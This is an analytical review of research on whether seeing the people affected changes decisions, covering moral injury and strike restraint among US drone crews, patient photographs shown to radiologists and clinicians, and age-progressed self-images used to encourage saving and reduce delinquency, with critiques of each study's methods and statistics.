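*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) examines which experiences matter most for moral injury. The researchers analysed questionnaires from about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), covering 16 kinds of "vicarious combat exposure" (combat experienced remotely) and support from colleagues and from leaders. They ran 128 analyses, testing each pairing of an exposure with a source of support against an overall moral injury score and three forms of moral injury, which concerned wrongs people had witnessed, wrongs they had committed themselves, and betrayal.

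Exposure was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility were especially strongly related to moral injury, above all to the witnessing form. This is broadly consistent with Campo's finding about unintended casualties. Support from leaders was related mainly to less betrayal. The link between non-combatant events and moral injury also varied with leader support, which sometimes seemed to protect people, but in other cases the pattern shifted as exposure increased.

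Colon Rivera and colleagues call exposure a "powerful driver" of moral injury, which is stronger than their evidence allows. Their questionnaire for moral injury, the Moral Injury Events Scale, includes questions about exposure to events that people consider wrong. Somebody who has often seen harm to civilians will therefore tend to score higher on both exposure and moral injury, so part of the relationship may come from the overlap between the two measures. The researchers also suggest that people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave. If that happens, a study of serving crews will underestimate the harm, and over time the crews could increasingly consist of the people least bothered by footage of victims.

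### Does seeing the target change whether crews fire?

Distress after a strike comes too late to help the person it killed. One pilot or sensor operator told Campo that he began thinking about a dead man's child about four days after the kill. What crews see on screen can reduce harm only if it affects their decision to fire, or at least their next such decision.

Some crew members hold back from killing. Four of Campo's 111 interviewees had avoided a strike because they were uncomfortable with killing. Two told their commanders, and the other two quietly rearranged the flying schedule. These cases count against Grossman's claim that people who kill from afar almost never refuse, although he was describing bomber and artillery crews who could not see their victims' faces. Two of Lee's interviewees eventually could no longer kill, even when the target was a confirmed enemy fighter and the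 strike was lawful. Lee's example is a sensor operator called Jake, who had to choose which of two men to strike and asked himself what right he had to decide. Jake later said he hated that he now seemed able to live with having killed.

Refusing to strike may save nobody, because another crew can take over. "If I don't do it, somebody else will have to," one of Campo's interviewees said. Four others disliked killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. Colleagues can also punish reluctance. After a pilot said he was "not a shooter", one crew member refused ever to fly with him again, believing that such people put troops on the ground at risk.

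Stronger evidence of restraint comes from 22 interviewees who said they had probably prevented unintended casualties. In each account, the crew had orders to strike but felt something was wrong with the situation, the identification of the target or the surrounding area. They looked further, then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate strike. Campo argues that this could not happen so often if distance made killing easy.

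Campo may be right, but he had no strike records or investigations to check the interviewees' belief that following orders would almost certainly have killed the wrong people. He also doesn't report how many strikes they took part in, how many bad ones they failed to stop or how many justified ones they delayed, so nobody can calculate a harmful-approval rate or a legitimate-approval rate from his figures. Doubt about the facts seems to have prompted them to act. Sympathy for the target may have made them look harder, but the stories would make just as much sense if the video had simply given them better information.

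Campo's study is also limited as a measure of restraint because he interviewed only people who had killed. His sample excluded anyone whom the camera had persuaded never to fire, as well as people who had already left. His information about those who left is confusing. Citing a psychologist at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, he writes in one place that Air Combat Command had removed fewer than ten people from drone flying over four years because of combat-related trauma. Elsewhere he cites the same psychologist for ten removals at a single wing because of "aversion to killing". The reason for the removals matters here because an operator's unwillingness to kill could be evidence of restraint, whereas trauma is a harm caused by the work.

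The closest figure to a rate of abandoned strikes comes from Lee, who says a crew might fire only once for every five or six times it starts seeking authorisation or receives a call for a possible strike. This rough estimate does not separate strikes that crews stopped from those that commanders refused or that ended because the target moved. Lee says the ratio depends on the rules of engagement, the operational environment and how close non-combatants are. Even if the camera often reveals a bystander, the rules of engagement may be the main reason the strike is then abandoned.

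None of these studies shows that seeing the target makes crews fire less often or reduces civilian deaths. Campo asked people only how the Air Force's switch to high-definition video had made them feel. If some squadrons received the new cameras before others, analysts could also have compared how often crews declined to fire and how many civilians died, allowing for differences in their missions.

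### When the camera makes a target look guilty

Long surveillance can also make it easier to fire. Coeckelbergh, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, argues that crews never start with a neutral view of a person and then decide whether to sympathise. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders may have put that person on a list before the crew looks, so the crew sees a target from the start. Commanders also tell crews what they are looking at.

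Suppose a crew sees a man digging beside a road at night. If they know nothing about him, they might think he is repairing a ditch. If an analyst has called him a bomb-maker, the same movements look like proof, and every extra hour of footage gives the crew more ordinary acts to interpret the same way. They may become more certain without becoming more accurate. This argument is theoretical, but it would be fairly easy to test by showing people identical footage with different labels and asking whether they would fire.

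Sometimes the footage that shows a man with his family also incriminates him. In *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, published by the Special Operations Association of America, former Reaper sensor operator Tanner Yackley recalls watching a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats. The man then walked to another compound, built a bomb and delivered it.

Crews also have a motive to believe the target is guilty, because it helps them live with the killing. "Knowing they were bad gave me mental buy-in," one told Campo. Another said he thought of the people he killed as terrorists, "so I'm ok with it". If the target was in fact attacking troops, this is a sound moral reason and there is nothing to correct. But the same thought would comfort a crew that had killed the wrong person, and it might discourage them from looking for evidence of the mistake before they strike.

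### What the exposure is worth

The harm to crews would be easier to justify if it protected civilians. Estimates of that harm depend on what is counted. SOAA cites a 2023 review in which 46–48% of drone operators had psychological consequences affecting their work or personal lives, more than ten times the share with marked PTSD symptoms in the 2014 survey. Fatigue adds to the strain. The spouses and partners Lee interviewed thought crews could manage two and a half to three years without a long break.

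Holding fire can distress crews too. One of Lee's interviewees, Ross, described adrenaline building up before a strike and subsiding after it. When civilians were nearby and the crew had to stop, he got no such release, and he had to leave behind someone who might go on to kill. A display that made crews more cautious could therefore save civilians but leave the crews worse off. It could also endanger the troops the crews were supposed to protect.

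Designers could make better use of the footage by choosing when crews see it. Before a strike, a clear view can reveal a child or a mistaken identity while the crew can still act on it. Afterwards, somebody has to look at the damage to find out whether the strike went wrong, but that need not always be the person who fired. Still, giving the job to an analyst would only shift some of the burden. Several squadrons asked Campo to interview their intelligence staff, often because at least one staff member had already shown signs of psychological strain.

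The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone operators and the intelligence staff who support them. According to SOAA, the study must assess how much they suffer from PTSD, moral injury, depression, burnout, anxiety and other conditions. That could give a much better estimate of how much the exposure harms them. To find out whether the exposure protects anyone on the ground, the Pentagon would also have to examine the strikes crews carried out and those they refused.

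## Patients' photographs beside medical images

Researchers can test the effect of seeing a person more easily with radiologists than with drone crews, because they can show radiologists the same scan with and without the patient's face. Many radiologists diagnose people they never meet. *Radiologist Adds a Human Touch* (Kraft, 2009) describes how Yehonatan Turner, a trainee at Shaare Zedek Medical Center in Jerusalem, tried to make CT scans feel less abstract by imagining that each patient was his father. *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists' approach to reading* (Ma, 2008) reports that he had noticed his attitude was different during ultrasound examinations, where he could see the patient. So he decided to put a photograph of the patient in each CT file. The photograph is a simple victim-salient display, because it shows the person whom a careless reading would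 hurt.

### Turner's experiment

*The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination* (Turner and Hadas-Halpern, 2008), a conference abstract, reports on 267 patients who let the hospital photograph them before a CT scan in January 2008. The picture appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the file. All 15 radiologists who read the scans said that they felt more empathy for the patients and that hospitals should use the photographs routinely. They also said the photographs made them more meticulous without making the scans take longer to read.

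The result that made headlines concerned incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a tumour found during a search for kidney stones. Three months later, the researchers had the same radiologists reread 30 scans with incidental findings, without the photographs. In 80% of these cases, the second report omitted the incidental findings.

The numbers vary between accounts. *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), gives 318 patients and 81 repeated scans, again with a drop of about 80%. It says researchers often update their data right up to the meeting, which may explain the difference. But three months later the society's own magazine went back to 267 patients and 30 scans (RSNA, 2009). According to the Daily Herald's *Should the radiologist see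 your face, too?*, Turner had not yet submitted the study to a journal when the newspapers covered it. It is unclear whether a full paper ever appeared.

### How choosing the scans could produce the drop

Much of the 80% figure could come from how the researchers chose the scans. Digital Health's *Patient pictures improve radiologist's care* explains that they reused scans in which a radiologist had already reported an incidental finding with the photograph present. Reporting many such findings is optional. One radiologist will mention a harmless cyst that another leaves out, and the same radiologist may decide differently on another day.

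Suppose that 100 scans each show a small cyst, and that any report has a 30% chance of mentioning it, with or without a photograph. The first reports, written with photographs, mention 30 cysts. The researchers then have only those 30 scans read again, without photographs. With the same 30% chance, about nine of the new reports mention the cyst, a drop of 70%, although the photographs had no effect. If the researchers had also repeated the other 70 scans, about 21 of those reports would have mentioned a cyst, bringing the total back to about 30.

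The study's numbers are close to those in this example. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Is better care a JPG away?*, radiologists reported incidental findings in 81 of the 318 scans with photographs, or about 25%. If every scan had contained a finding that radiologists could choose to report or leave out, and chance alone had decided which they did, selection would have produced a drop of about 75%. The actual drop from selection was probably smaller, because many scans likely contained nothing to report and some findings were likely too obvious to leave out. Still, we can't tell from the 80% figure how much of the drop the photographs caused.

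Turner also ran a fairer comparison, described in AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008). He randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups, and radiologists read each scan twice, three months apart. They saw the photograph only at the first reading for 32 scans, only at the second for 38, and at neither for the 26 control scans.

| When the photograph appeared | Average words with photograph | Average words without | Recommendations with photograph | Recommendations without |
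|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading only | 55.25 | 49.13 | 10 | 3 |
| Second reading only | 62.03 | 42.42 | 7 | 1 |

AuntMinnie describes the recommendation figures as averages per report, but ten recommendations would hardly fit in 55 words. The figures more likely count the reports that contained a recommendation.

The results from the group that saw the photographs second largely address the concern about selection. If the researchers had chosen scans because the first reports were unusually detailed, the second reports should have been less detailed in both groups. Boredom with a repeated scan would have had the same effect. Instead, this group's reports were almost 20 words longer at the second reading, when the photograph appeared. With the two groups combined, which roughly cancels out the effect of order, reports were about 13 words longer with a photograph. Ma also reports more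 incidental findings with a photograph in both groups, but no consistent pattern in the control group.

The photographs probably did change what radiologists wrote, but by much less than the 80% figure suggests. Across the two groups, radiologists noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without, a drop of about a third. If 80% of the original findings went unreported in similar scans while the total fell by only a third, the second readings must have included many findings that the first had left out. One would expect this if chance played a large part in which findings radiologists mentioned.

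The radiologists could see whether there was a face on the screen, and they may have guessed what their colleague hoped to find. It is also unclear whether the extra findings were correct or helped any patient. *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality*, a radiologist's article in Diagnostic Imaging, points out that most people have a cyst or a small benign tumour somewhere. Finding it can lead to more scans, more radiation, a biopsy and weeks of anxiety, just to confirm that it is harmless.

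### Empathy, information and identity

A patient's photograph could improve a radiologist's work in at least three ways. It could arouse empathy, so that the radiologist takes more care, provide clinical information that the scan lacks, or reveal that the scan belongs to somebody else. Only the first depends on moral proximity, because a radiologist who felt nothing for the patient could still use the photograph to spot jaundice or a mismatched scan.

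Turner's experiment could not separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of extra clinical information. He told Kraft about a photograph of an older man with what looked like bruising around the eyes, a possible sign of brain injury. A radiologist who saw it might write a longer report either out of sympathy or because the bruising showed where to look. The result is useful to designers outside medicine only if sympathy explains at least part of it, because a photograph of someone whose insurance claim is about to be denied will rarely contain evidence about whether the claim is valid.

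Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues attached a camera to portable X-ray machines at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta so that each X-ray came with a photograph. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (2019) gives many examples of useful clinical information from these photographs. One showed an ulcer on a patient's third toe, which showed the radiologist where to look for a bone infection. Others showed whether a patient was lying down or sitting up, which affects how a radiologist looks for free air in the abdomen. Tridandapani, Bhatti and a third author are affiliated with Camerad Technologies, the company behind the camera, so they have a financial interest in its success. The team also selected the cases to illustrate benefits, so they cannot show how often a photograph helps or misleads.

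Elizabeth Krupinski, who studies how radiologists look at images, measured the effect more systematically in *Impact of patient photos on detection accuracy, decision confidence, and eye-tracking parameters* (2019). Six radiologists looked for tubes and central lines (catheters placed in large veins) on 37 chest and abdominal X-rays. With a photograph, they detected feeding and stomach tubes more accurately and reported fewer central lines that weren't there. They were also more confident about tubes. A large photograph added about three seconds to the reading. A tube in a patient's nose is visible in a photograph of the face, which could explain the improvement without empathy.

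Photographs can also compete with the scan for attention. Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*, tracked the eyes of ten radiologists as they checked 21 chest X-rays for tubes and lines. The radiologists spent less time looking at the X-ray when there was a photograph, because they kept glancing at the photograph. They rated their preference for having photographs at 6.1 out of 10, and most wanted to see the neck and chest. Their choice of these over the face suggests that they didn't mainly want a reminder that the patient was human.

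To test empathy directly, researchers would need to hold the information constant. They could give one group of radiologists the photograph and another group a written note that confirms the patient's identity and lists everything medically relevant in the photograph, such as "bruising around both eyes". If the first group still read the medical images more carefully, seeing the face would be the likely reason.

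### Catching the wrong patient

The evidence that photographs help people notice mix-ups is much better. In radiology, a wrong-patient error can mean that one person's X-ray ends up in another person's file. Tridandapani and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least 67 wrong-patient errors among 1.7 million examinations at one large hospital, or about one in 25,000. They also summarise three laboratory studies in which radiologists read X-rays with simulated errors:

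| Study | Errors caught without photographs | Errors caught with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 64% |
| Second | 0% | 94.4% |
| Third | 31% | 77% |

These are large improvements, but errors in the laboratory must have been far more common than one in 25,000, and people are better at spotting things that turn up often. The summary also gives no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show how often radiologists questioned X-rays that were in the right file. The studies also differ on interpretation time. In his master's thesis, *Minimizing Patient Misidentification Errors in Radiology with Digital Photographs*, Tridandapani found that the average fell from 32 minutes to 24 with photographs, whereas Krupinski found that it rose slightly.

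At Emory, the photographs revealed two real mix-ups in roughly the first 8,000 examinations. In one, a trainee comparing a woman's X-ray with one from six days earlier noticed that the two photographs showed different people. The radiologist who read the earlier X-ray had missed the error because he or she had not looked at the photograph, which was optional to view and came at the end of the image series.

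Some X-ray technologists at Emory pushed the camera's trigger aside or unplugged the camera, according to *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* (Wick, Tridandapani and colleagues, 2023). They were worried about patients' privacy and dignity, and they suspected that the hospital was using the system to monitor staff. Radiologists were also concerned, because some photographs showed patients in a very vulnerable state, such as on breathing tubes in intensive care. The technologists stood next to the patients, and partly out of concern for them, they disabled a device that might have protected those patients.

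Hospitals have also tested photographs on the screens where doctors and nurses order drugs, tests and procedures. To estimate how often clinicians place orders for the wrong patient, researchers count "retract-and-reorder" events, in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes and then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. When researchers telephoned clinicians straight after such events, they confirmed that 76% were wrong-patient orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

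In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to more than 2.5 million orders in a Boston emergency department. They found 186 events per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 with one. After adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were, they found that the odds of an event were 43% lower with a photograph. The department did not assign photographs at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. But those patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders, so having fewer of them in the photographed group should have made the photographs look less effective. The overall rate of errors was flat before the hospital's campaign to photograph patients and fell once it began.

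*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result at children's hospitals in Atlanta. The study analysed 3.4 million order sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient. The odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower when the patient had a photograph.

A randomised trial makes it more likely that the photographs themselves caused these differences. Jason Adelman of Columbia University led a team that assigned clinicians to see a photograph in a banner at the top of the record, in a pop-up they had to click through, in both places or in neither. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2018) lists 10,426 participants at three medical centres. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves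 Patient Safety* that all three ways of showing the photograph significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, but it doesn't say by how much. Adding the pop-up to the banner made no significant difference, and Adelman argues that the pop-up isn't worth the interruption.

The order-entry studies show that a photograph can change what people do, but not that it makes them care more. A clinician in an emergency department has often just met the patient, so the photograph can prevent an error simply by showing someone else. Text prompts also helped in an earlier trial by Adelman's group, where asking clinicians to confirm the patient's name, sex and age with a click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and making them type in the patient's initials, sex and age cut the odds by 41%. The order-entry studies also count only mistakes that clinicians themselves caught within minutes, so they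 cannot show how many unnoticed mistakes the photographs prevented.

### Fewer recommendations for more scans

By far the largest study of photographs and radiologists' judgement found the opposite effect from Turner's. Guenette and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging*, analysed 60,543 reports on head and neck scans from a group of American hospitals. For 18.2% of the reports, the patient's record included a photograph. The odds that the radiologist recommended another scan were 15% lower for these reports, after accounting for the patient's age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation, the complexity of the case, and differences between individual radiologists.

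Radiologists recommended more imaging in only 7.5% of all reports, so a 15% reduction in odds is a difference of about one percentage point, not 15. The odds ratio of 0.85 implies rates of roughly 7.7% without a photograph and 6.6% with one, or 11 fewer recommendations per 1,000 reports. That could still affect many people, because radiologists write millions of reports a year.

It is unclear whether those patients were better off. When a radiologist doesn't recommend more imaging, the patient could avoid a pointless scan or have a cancer diagnosed later. There is also no obviously correct rate of recommendations to compare with. AuntMinnie's *Order variation high among rads for CT, MRI head and neck imaging* describes an analysis in which individual radiologists recommended more imaging in 0.8% to 22% of reports, with most of the variation coming from their own preferences. To find out whether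 photographs improved care, researchers would have to follow patients and count the useless scans and the missed diseases.

Guenette and colleagues suggest that the photograph may make the encounter more personal. They may be right, but Turner offered much the same explanation for radiologists recommending more. A sympathetic radiologist might order another scan to be safe, or might want to save the patient the trouble. Because this explanation fits either result, it is of little use to designers trying to predict what a photograph will do. The result may also have an explanation that doesn't involve empathy. Patients with a photograph may differ from other patients in ways that the adjustment missed. For example, they may be regular patients, and the radiologist can already answer questions from their older scans. The researchers also knew only that the record contained a photograph when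 the radiologist signed the report, not whether the radiologist had looked at it.

The two studies also covered different stages of use. Turner's photographs were new to his colleagues, and James Thrall, then chairman of the American College of Radiology, suggested to Kraft that the effect might fade over time. If it did, one would expect a smaller effect in a large routine dataset, but fading alone would not reverse the effect's direction.

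### Whether a face makes the reading less fair

Any empathy that photographs arouse may be uneven. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions, partly because people feel it more readily for those who are attractive or who resemble them. Guenette and his co-authors raise a similar concern about their own finding, writing that a photograph may make the decision "more subject to personal feelings" (quoted in Radiology Business, *Does placing a patient's photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*).

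This objection is especially strong in radiology, where anonymity may be an advantage. The Daily Herald retells a case from a 2004 article by the paediatrician Richard Garcia. A black girl had a cough and fever that never went away, and the doctors who examined her didn't recognise cystic fibrosis, which many doctors associate with white patients. When she was eight, a radiologist who had never met her looked at her chest X-ray and asked, "Who's the kid with CF?" Most patients receive the diagnosis by the age of two. One case can't show how often this happens, but hospitals could lose this advantage if they added a patient's photograph to every scan.

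Turner conceded to RSNA's magazine that radiologists might respond differently to attractive and unattractive patients. He said doctors who meet their patients already have the same biases. That is true, but the radiologist in Garcia's story was useful because he or she gave a second opinion that did not depend on the girl's appearance. If everyone who handles a case sees the same face, they may all make the same mistake. Turner also said that his radiologists had reported no effect of attractiveness, "but of course there is no way to measure that". Researchers could in fact measure it by attaching different faces to the same scan at random and comparing the reports.

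Guenette and colleagues tested whether the link between photographs and recommendations differed by race. They found no clear difference. The ratio between the effects was 0.99, where 1 means identical effects, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.46. If a photograph cut the odds of a recommendation by 15% in one racial group, these data would be compatible with anything from a cut of about 41% to a rise of about 24% in another. Their statement that radiologists' decisions "do not appear to be modified due to implicit racial bias" is therefore too reassuring, because the study could not reliably have detected a moderate racial bias. The data also don't cover bias related to attractiveness, weight or clothing.

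The risk is smaller when the photograph serves only to identify the patient, because clinicians can notice that a face is the wrong one whether or not they like it. Salmasian and colleagues found no significant difference between white patients and others in how much photographs reduced wrong-patient orders, and their estimate was more precise than Guenette's. But patients can benefit only if the hospital has photographed them. At the Atlanta children's hospitals, the odds of having a photograph were 11% lower for black patients than for white patients, and 23% lower for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic patients. Rzewnicki and colleagues suspect that staff find it easier to take photographs in outpatient clinics, which some groups of patients may visit less often. If so, hospitals could narrow the gap by also photographing patients on the wards.

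## Age-progressed pictures of oneself

Some displays show users a picture of their own face that software has altered to look decades older. Designers have mostly used these pictures to persuade people to save for retirement or stay out of trouble, so the person who might be harmed is the user in later life. Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* describes a commercial example, a website by the American broker Merrill Edge that aged visitors' webcam photos while showing them facts about retirement savings.

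### The future self as a stranger

People often do things that they know will harm them later. One explanation is that they care little about their future selves. In 1736 the philosopher Joseph Butler observed that if today's self and tomorrow's self were really different people, today's self would have no special reason to care what happened to tomorrow's. Derek Parfit, who developed this idea in the 20th century, gave the example of a boy who starts smoking although he knows that he may suffer greatly for it in fifty years. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves against us.

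Future self-continuity is psychologists' term for the sense of being linked to one's later self. In a common test, people see seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and choose the pair that best represents their present and future selves. *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues, 2011) cites research in which people who felt more continuity had more financial assets. It also cites a brain-imaging study in which thinking about one's future self produced activity similar to thinking about a stranger. Neither result shows that weak continuity causes people to save too little. People with savings may find old age more pleasant to think about, and so feel closer to their future selves.

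If the theory is right, a vivid picture should make the later self feel less like a stranger and lead people to give later consequences more weight now. Hershfield and colleagues suspect that people rarely imagine being old, and that they imagine it only vaguely when they do. They made the images by feeding photographs of each participant's face into software that built a three-dimensional model and then changed its shape and skin texture to simulate ageing. An artist turned the hair grey.

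### Saving imaginary money

Hershfield and colleagues ran four small experiments. In the first two, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and looked into a virtual mirror, where they saw a face that moved when they did. In the other two, participants used a web page to choose what share of their pay to save.

| Experiment | Participants | What the comparison group saw | Result with own aged face, against comparison |
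|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual mirror | 50 | Own current face | $172 against $80 put into retirement savings, out of an imaginary $1,000 |
| Virtual mirror | 21 | Another participant's aged face | More patient choices across three money tasks |
| Web page, face changes expression | 42 | Own current face | 6.8% against 5.2% of pay saved |
| Web page, neutral face | 40 | Own current face | 6.2% against 4.4% of pay saved |

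In the third experiment, the picture also previewed the consequences of the participant's choice. As participants moved a slider towards more saving, the older face began to smile. In the comparison group, the young face grew sadder to reflect having less money to spend. Participants might simply have moved the slider to make the face smile, so the fourth experiment kept the faces neutral, and it found a similar gap in saving between the groups.

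The second experiment supports the theory best because both groups saw an old face, so a reminder of ageing cannot explain the difference between them. But the experiment had only 21 participants, and its result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The first experiment passed that threshold only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in just the predicted direction. The standard two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

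Nobody in these experiments put real money into a pension. The second experiment included some real payments, but only for choices between a small sum now and a slightly larger one within 75 days. Participants chose during or soon after seeing the picture, so the experiments could not show how long any effect lasts. Hershfield and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### Nearly 49,000 savers in Mexico

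Two of the original researchers, Hershfield and Daniel Goldstein, later joined a test with real pensions. *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which randomly divided 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund into two groups. Throughout August 2018, both groups received emails, text messages and app notifications encouraging them to save. The messages linked one group straight to the savings app and the other to a page where customers could take a selfie and see themselves about 20 years older. Below the picture was a question about how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well.

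| Step | Aged-picture group (24,427) | Comparison group (24,426) |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the selfie page | 45% | – |
| Took a selfie | 28% | – |
| Clicked from the picture to the savings app | 10.5% | – |
| Made a one-time contribution | 412 people (1.7%) | 355 people (1.5%) |

The picture group therefore had 57 more contributors among more than 24,000 people. Because most of the group never took a selfie, the effect on those who saw the picture could be larger. If all 57 were among the 6,843 people who took a selfie, about one viewer in 120 contributed because of the picture.

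Even this small effect is uncertain. Before the trial, the researchers registered two main yes-or-no outcomes: whether customers signed up for recurring deposits, and whether they made any voluntary contribution. Neither differed significantly between the groups. The researchers decided only later to analyse one-time contributions separately. The counts give a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes.

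The picture group also contributed 54% more money in total, or about 589,000 extra pesos. Robalino and colleagues advise caution, because so few people contributed that a handful of large deposits could account for much of the gap.

They are less cautious about cost, saying in their abstract that the intervention increased savings by almost 500 times what it cost. They projected that figure for all 2.2 million app users, assuming the fund would send only emails and notifications, which are nearly free. In the trial, 40% of first visits to the selfie page came from text messages, so a campaign without them would probably reach fewer people. The trial itself cost about 222,000 pesos for the software, web page and texts, and produced less than three pesos of extra savings for each peso spent.

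Robalino and colleagues acknowledge that the selfie page could have worked by making people curious or by holding their attention on the savings decision for longer, so the picture itself may not be what matters. UCLA Anderson Review reports on another field study in Mexico, in which about 3% of people encouraged to think about their future self signed up for automatic saving, compared with 1% of those who were not. *Looking Back From the Future*, a 2021 paper on a related virtual-reality exercise, describes aged images and imagination exercises as similarly effective, although the images demand less of the user.

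An aged face can also put people off. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly assigned 203 workers in Hong Kong to see either an aged or a current photograph of themselves. Those who saw the aged one felt more negative emotions towards their future selves. These emotions were linked to feeling less close to those selves, whereas the theory requires aged pictures to make people feel closer.

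### Letters, quizzes and Facebook messages

Crime resembles failing to save because the reward usually comes immediately and the punishment later, if at all. The criminologist Jean-Louis van Gelder reasoned that young people might break fewer rules if they could picture their future selves more clearly.

The first study in Van Gelder, Hershfield and Nordgren's *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency* (2013) used letters instead of pictures. Young adults wrote to themselves either 20 years or three months in the future, then said how they would respond to a series of temptations, such as a chance to buy stolen computers cheaply. Those who had written to the more distant self said they were less inclined to break the law, though the study didn't test what they would actually do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is juvenile delinquency a failure of imagination?* points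 out that the three-month letter was a demanding comparison, because an arrest would often come within three months. Both groups therefore had reason to think about being caught.

The second study gave people a chance to cheat for real money. Participants first saw either their current face or an aged version of it in a virtual mirror. They then took a trivia quiz that was almost impossible to score well on honestly. The answers were on the last page of the booklet, and participants marked their own work and claimed a cash prize for a high score. Those who had seen their aged face were significantly less likely to cheat and, according to the Association for Psychological Science, almost never took money they had not earned.

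*Friends with My Future Self* (van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues, 2015) then tested whether an avatar could change behaviour outside the laboratory. The participants were 133 Dutch pupils aged 16 to 19 who agreed to befriend an avatar on Facebook. At one school the avatar was 15 years older than the pupil, and for a week it sent a daily message, such as a request to describe a typical day three years from now. At the other school the avatar was the pupil's current age and asked about the present. For the week before the messages began and the week after they ended, pupils reported how often they had done things like skip school, drink, steal or hit someone.

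The average delinquency score fell slightly at the first school and rose slightly at the second. The difference between these changes was not quite significant (p = 0.06). It was further from significance (p = 0.14) when the researchers included a question about cheating on tests, which they had dropped because they did not know whether both schools had held tests.

The researchers gave each school a single treatment so that pupils in different groups would not discuss their treatments with each other. But anything else that happened at one school could then look like an effect of the avatar. About two-fifths of the difference between the groups came from truancy, which rose at the comparison school and stayed at zero among the pupils with older avatars. An event at the comparison school could easily explain that rise. Only 87 pupils finished the study, and more dropped out at the school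 with the older avatars.

### Convicted offenders

*Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022) tested a longer exercise on 24 convicted men in the Netherlands, 20 on probation and four in prison. Each man wore a headset, sat at a virtual table and sorted cards with statements such as "I have debts" by whether they applied to him. He then pulled a lever to "travel" ten years ahead into the body of his older self. As his older self, he sorted the same habits into good and bad, then recorded advice that he heard after returning to his present body.

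A week later, the 21 men who were still taking part reported an average of 2.8 of nine self-defeating behaviours, down from 3.3. Even with a one-tailed test, this drop was not significant (p = 0.07). Only drinking (from 11 men to six) and spending more than intended (from 15 to 11) fell significantly. With nine separate tests, one or two such results could be due to chance. The men had also judged their own bad habits in an exercise the week before, so they may have been reluctant to admit to them.

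The study had no randomised control group. The researchers later surveyed 23 other offenders twice, a week apart, without the exercise, and found no significant change, which makes it less likely that the drop came from answering the same questions twice. But this second group started with an average of only 2.3 behaviours, so it had less room to improve, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

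A week after the session, the men saw fewer opportunities ahead of them than they had immediately after it. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have made them realise how far their past choices had narrowed their options, and that this may be a necessary step towards change. But that realisation could equally discourage someone who already doubts that he has much of a future.

### The FutureU trial

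The best test so far is a randomised trial of FutureU, a programme that van Gelder's team developed with the Dutch probation service as a partner. *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (2026) reports the results for 321 first-year university students. All of them set personal goals, and the researchers randomly assigned 107 to each of three groups:

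- The app group took a selfie, which the app aged by ten years, and was asked to spend about five minutes a day for three weeks on exercises with a chatbot and the older self.
- The virtual-reality group had three half-hour sessions, a week apart, in which students switched between their present and older bodies and interviewed themselves.
- The control group set goals but received no further help.

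The researchers predicted that the programme would strengthen students' identification with their future self, orientation towards the future, consideration of future consequences, and commitment to goals. They also expected students to be better at achieving their goals and to show less self-defeating behaviour, such as missing classes. The table shows how much each of the two treated groups changed relative to the control group, in standard deviations. Positive numbers are improvements, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

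| Outcome | App, first three weeks | Virtual reality, first three weeks | App, next six months | Virtual reality, next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness of the future self | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Connectedness to the future self | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Positive feeling about the future | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.17 (n.s.) | −0.13 (n.s.) |
| Future orientation | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
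| Self-defeating behaviour | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) |

The programme clearly changed how students thought about their future selves in the short term. Subtracting the later losses from the early gains leaves about a third or less of the improvement in vividness and connectedness after six months, and none of the small advantage in future orientation. The paper's description of these gains as having "slightly decreased" understates the decline.

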